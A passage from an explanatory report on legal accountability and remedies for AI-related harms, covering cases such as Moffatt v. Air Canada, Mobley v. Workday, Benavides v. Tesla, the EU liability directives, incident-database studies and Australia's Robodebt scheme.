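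The thesis holds only while the arrangement stays as it is. If the platforms that host agents had required each operator to register, the maintainer would have had someone to question. Some of the 20 conditions, such as an agent's inability to feel remorse, matter only to someone who wants to punish the agent itself. One interviewee observed that people sue a dog's owner rather than the dog. The researchers tried their questions on a single system, which they picked because it made a compelling illustration. To show that these conditions make accountability impossible rather than difficult, they would also need to test systems whose makers did answer for a harm.

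### Moffatt v. Air Canada: the deployer answers

Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But another page on the site said the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total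 of C$812.02.

The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked or who had built it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, had dealt with only one company and could state the exact loss. The job applicant has none of these advantages. The decision does not bind other courts, though they could easily apply its reasoning in any case where a company's chatbot misinforms a customer.

### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be liable?

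Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software. According to his complaint, all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He relies on *disparate impact*, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended it to.

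US employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims against Workday but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers using its software. Those employers had allegedly delegated part of hiring to the software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others.

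Workday could object that employers do not control it as they would an agent, since they can neither inspect its scoring rules nor supervise each score. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the law requires only a right of control, even one the employer rarely uses. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a score or end the contract. On this view, a vendor is an agent if it ranks candidates but not if it only stores their applications. The distinction seems sensible, but applying it depends heavily on how much weight each employer gave the score, which rejected applicants seldom know.

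In June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to go ahead, including those of applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal midway through the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

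The parties now dispute who may sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim since Lin provisionally allowed a group action in May 2025. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability claims. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date of the class-action hearing. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

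If the group breaks up, few applicants could afford to sue alone, and they can expect little federal help. Maatman and colleagues note that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, told its staff to close every investigation based on disparate impact.

### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, was killed, and Dillon Angulo, who was standing there with her, was seriously injured.

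Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, and that he had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed and had failed to warn them properly of its limits. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla:

| | Losses | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
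|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.0 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, and McGee had already settled separately. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

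The two sides disputed the evidence for years. The plaintiffs said that the car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, and that Tesla then told them it could not find the data. An expert they hired recovered the data from the car's computer and showed that Tesla had received it. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose. Most crash victims could not afford such an expert, and without one the jury might have heard mainly about the phone.

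Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Business groups add that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to U.S. Chamber's *Benavides v Tesla Inc*. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages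 to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

If the appeals court struck out only the punitive damages, the division of fault would still matter, because the jury held a negligent driver responsible without assigning him all the blame.

### The EU's two liability directives

A European victim of a similar crash would not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm that defects in their products cause. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Makers of defective components are also liable, as are companies that substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU,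 the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. A contribution to the harm by a third party, such as a driver, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a court that found Autopilot defective could make Tesla pay Angulo's whole loss and leave it to recover a share from McGee. European courts would probably set the loss itself much lower.

The directive also makes the evidence easier to get. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

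- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If a defect is established and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

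The directive also addresses Matthias's argument. Its recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. But foreseeability still matters in one defence. Unless national law removes this defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

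The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not count by themselves, so neither the rejected applicant nor Moffatt could claim. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

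In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with some of the remaining cases. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including those against deployers, and could have covered discrimination where national law allows compensation for it. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

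Supporters of the withdrawal said that the AI Act and the revised product rules were enough, and that adding more rules before anyone knew how those laws worked would increase costs and confusion. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that companies and victims would face different rules in each member state, which large technology companies can handle more easily than small ones. Some critics had thought the draft too weak because claimants would still have had to prove fault.

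Under existing EU equality law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But the Court of Justice ruled in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant who met the job's requirements had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. A court may hold a refusal to disclose any information against the employer, but only after the applicant has brought a case.

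## Obtaining a correction or compensation

Suppose the applicant now knows that the two-year gap led to the rejection, and that the employer is accountable for using the software. The cheapest way to change the outcome is to ask the employer to reconsider. If that fails, the applicant can complain to a regulator or an ombudsman, and after that go to court, alone or with others. Each step usually takes longer than the last.

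### Asking the deployer to reconsider

A deployer can correct a decision faster than anyone else, because it holds the file and needs nobody's permission. Requesting a correction requires little of the affected person, and in the EU the GDPR entitles people to have a human review certain fully automated decisions. But the deployer is judging its own conduct, and it may begin by doubting the complaint. When a user complained about a chatbot run by NEDA, a US organisation for people with eating disorders, a NEDA vice-president accused the user of making it up. NEDA acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and further evidence.

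*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 disputes in depth, including the NEDA dispute. Organisations gave way quickly when the harm was immediate, its source was obvious and they had an easy alternative. Within days of the 2020 results, for example, the UK government withdrew an algorithm that had set school-leavers' grades. It did so because it could use teachers' grades instead and because student protests put it under pressure that a single rejected applicant couldn't apply.

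A deployer may handle every complaint fairly and still miss the underlying fault. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city that publishes a register of the algorithmic systems it uses. One entry describes Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people have written from the legislation, and the caseworker makes the final decision. If someone complains about a refusal, the city sends the complaint to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible. A participant from a civil society group said that the register did not make clear how the city would handle such a complaint in practice.

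The researchers also read the city's assessment of how Avola affects fundamental rights, which the register mentions but does not publish. The city did not track error metrics. When asked which ones they used, its staff had written that "it happens" but was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

Suppose Avola relied on an out-of-date record, and caseworkers wrongly refused benefits to 40 people a year as a result. Ten of those people complain, each to a different caseworker, who corrects that one file and closes the case. Only those ten get their benefits. Nobody asks the developer to fix the fault, because each caseworker has seen it only once. Counting complaints by cause would probably have revealed it.

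The study does not show that this happened. It had eight participants, and the failures it describes are scenarios that the researchers derived using a safety engineering method. They found no evidence of rights violations in the city's assessment. But without counting errors, the city cannot show that Avola is free of such a fault.

### Complaining to a regulator or ombudsman

A regulator can demand records that the affected person would never see, and complaining to one usually costs nothing. Regulators can also stop a practice, as when the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Xiao, Zou and colleagues found in *What Comes After Harm?* that cases brought by regulators were far more likely to have concrete consequences than those brought by private parties. However, fines generally go to the state, so a successful complaint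 may leave the person who made it no better off.

Some companies do not pay their fines. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company. Pi and colleagues report that it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no presence in Europe and is outside the authorities' jurisdiction.

An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies and can mediate between the parties. The Dutch city must cooperate with its municipal ombudsman, but the ombudsman depends on what the city has written down. The rights assessment mentions "legal tests" of Avola before launch without describing them, so an ombudsman could not use it to check whether the software applies the law correctly.

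Benefits claimants can also appeal to a hearing, as they could before agencies used AI. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, examined what North Carolina has added for people affected by the state's own AI systems. They read 49 policy documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. As of 8 September 2026, they found no AI-specific right to notice, challenge or correction that a claimant could invoke:

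| | What the state has written | What a claimant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Agencies "shall provide notice" to people whom their use of AI may affect | Nothing if no notice comes, because the same document says it creates no enforceable right |
| Challenge | A recommendation to set up a public feedback mechanism by December 2026 | Give an opinion once it exists, though its stated purpose is to measure public sentiment and improve tools |
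| Correction | A recommendation to appoint "AI Liaisons" by December 2027, to whom people could escalate concerns | Nothing yet |

The state's plan also says that AI will not make final decisions on benefits. That keeps a person responsible for each decision, but it does not give the claimant a new way to complain.

The claimant can still use the general appeal, which goes from a county hearing to a state hearing and then to court, and can read the case file during the appeal. An appeal could well correct the award. But claimants who do not know that AI was used have little reason to ask about it, so the software might not be examined at the hearing, just as the caseworkers did not examine it in the Avola example.

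North Carolina gives stronger remedies against individuals who misuse AI. Someone whose likeness appears in a realistic AI-generated private image can sue for damages and an order to destroy the image. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest that the difference exists partly because the governor's office can order agencies to list their systems, but only the legislature can create a right to sue. They studied only the rules, so they cannot say how many claimants lose benefits because of an AI error or how many win them back.

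### Going to court

A court can order an organisation to disclose evidence, reverse a decision or pay compensation. Small claims can succeed when the evidence is simple, as Moffatt's screenshot was. A court in Milan ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for the damage its autocomplete suggestions had done to his reputation. But a sum like that would not pay for an expert witness, and a rejected applicant would probably need one to show how a hiring model treats gaps in a CV.

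A successful individual challenge may also not help anyone else. Arkansas used an algorithm to allot hours of home care to people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and nearly half of them had their care cut substantially. According to Pi and colleagues, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the algorithm. The state eventually abandoned the algorithm after lawsuits and a public outcry.

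Suing as a group spreads the cost and makes a pattern easier to prove, but it can take many years, as the applicants suing Workday are finding. In Idaho, Medicaid recipients challenged a formula that set their care budgets, and the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest cuts to their budgets, an argument they could make without knowing how the formula worked. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. The state had still not fully introduced the replacement when Pi and colleagues wrote, 14 years into the dispute.

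### How often reported harms lead to a remedy

Xiao and colleagues studied the responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, the collection of press-reported cases. They first read a sample of 200 to develop ten categories of response, grouped under four goals. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to identify from the summaries and linked articles which responses had occurred across the full set and who had made them. They checked its output against human coding of 200 incidents and found it correct 87% of the time about the type of response and 79% of the time about who was involved.

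| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statement by the responsible party (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% | Investigation (34%), legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 25% | Removal of content or product recall (11%), penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 20% | Design changes (11%), change in law or policy (7%), discontinuation of a product or feature (4%) |

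An incident can appear in several rows. The top row, "Acknowledgement", is broader than its name suggests because it includes statements in which a company denied wrongdoing.

The 25% figure for remedy includes fines and product recalls, so it overstates what affected people received. Only 65 incidents involved compensation. However, the ten categories don't include reversed decisions, so the study might not have counted an agency restoring someone's benefits as a remedy. The model's errors matter most for rare responses, where misclassifying a few dozen incidents could change the result considerably. But these errors are unlikely to explain why companies that develop or sell AI made statements in 46% of incidents and paid compensation in 5%.

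*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found few voluntary official responses even from publicly identified organisations. It used a different collection, the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents. In 2023, the database's editors began tagging reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledged an incident. Only 48 incidents had any such tags, and 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the editors' definition. Some recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers, and others quoted a company that had answered a journalist's question, often by blaming someone else. Only five tagged reports were official responses that an organisation had volunteered, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages.

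The study found no link between having an identifiable responsible party and better accountability. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with tagged responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, such as fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school, which led to a police investigation and calls for new laws.

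That comparison mixes responses from those responsible with responses from others, because the responses to the deepfakes came from parents, police and politicians rather than from whoever made the images. The public may react strongly when nobody knows who is responsible, but victims cannot sue a person they cannot find. The safer conclusion is that identifying a company does not by itself make it respond. Some other body has to be able to compel it. Richards and colleagues found that legislators had held the company to account in three of the seven cases where a company had harmed users of its own system and a response followed.

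Neither study shows what share of all AI harms end in a remedy, because both collections rely mainly on news coverage and miss unreported harms. This could make remedies seem either more or less common than they are. Journalists prefer surprising or serious cases, in which companies are under more pressure to pay, but when a bank quietly refunds a customer, the case goes unreported. The AI Incident Database also relies almost entirely on English-language reports, many of them submitted by a few editors. Some lawsuits were still unresolved when the researchers collected their data, so compensation may have followed later.

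The studies also don't compare these cases with decisions made entirely by people. Victims received compensation in 6% of incidents, but people wrongly refused loans or benefits may fare just as badly when no software is involved. A fair test would follow similar automated and non-automated decisions at one agency and compare how many people complained, how many won and how long it took. The current figures show that remedies are uncommon in reported AI cases, but they don't show that AI made them less common.

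### Robodebt from start to finish

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved nearly every route described above. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services compared the income recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records. Since the tax records did not show when people earned the money, the software used *income averaging*, which divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

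Take someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

| | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
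| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that steady earnings are unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

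The department then asked recipients to prove that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they could not. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might have needed payslips more than five years old. The department was effectively using a guess as evidence and leaving recipients to disprove it. Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the later class action, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000, according to the AAP News article *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

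Some recipients appealed and won. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the method against others.

Complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman failed because a senior official intentionally misled its investigators in 2017, and the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 had mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The government changed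 course only after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, said in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November it announced it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

The class action began the same month. The Conversation reports that the government settled a year later, agreeing to repay A$751 million it had collected and to add A$112 million in interest. The settlement paid nothing for the victims' distress, and according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025), about half of them would have received less than A$100 in interest.

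A new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, in August 2022. Its July 2023 report found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The evidence it uncovered gave the claimants grounds to challenge the first settlement, and they appealed in September 2024.

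The Federal Court approved a second robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Victims who missed the final registration deadline in May 2026 get nothing from the new fund. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says claimants who chose a fixed sum should be paid between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, almost nine years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

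Few officials faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption body did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was not enough.

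Robodebt used fixed rules, not machine learning. Anyone who knew that the software divided annual income by 26 could see the mistake, and Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, had warned about it in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The complexity of modern AI therefore cannot explain why the scheme lasted so long. Automation let the department send huge numbers of demands, but officials hid the legal problem, put the burden of proof on recipients and carried on after losing appeals. A more explainable model would not have prevented any of that. Machine learning could still have made the scheme harder to stop. If a trained model had estimated each person's income from hundreds of details, the debts could have been just as wrong, and Whiteford could not have found the error with simple arithmetic.
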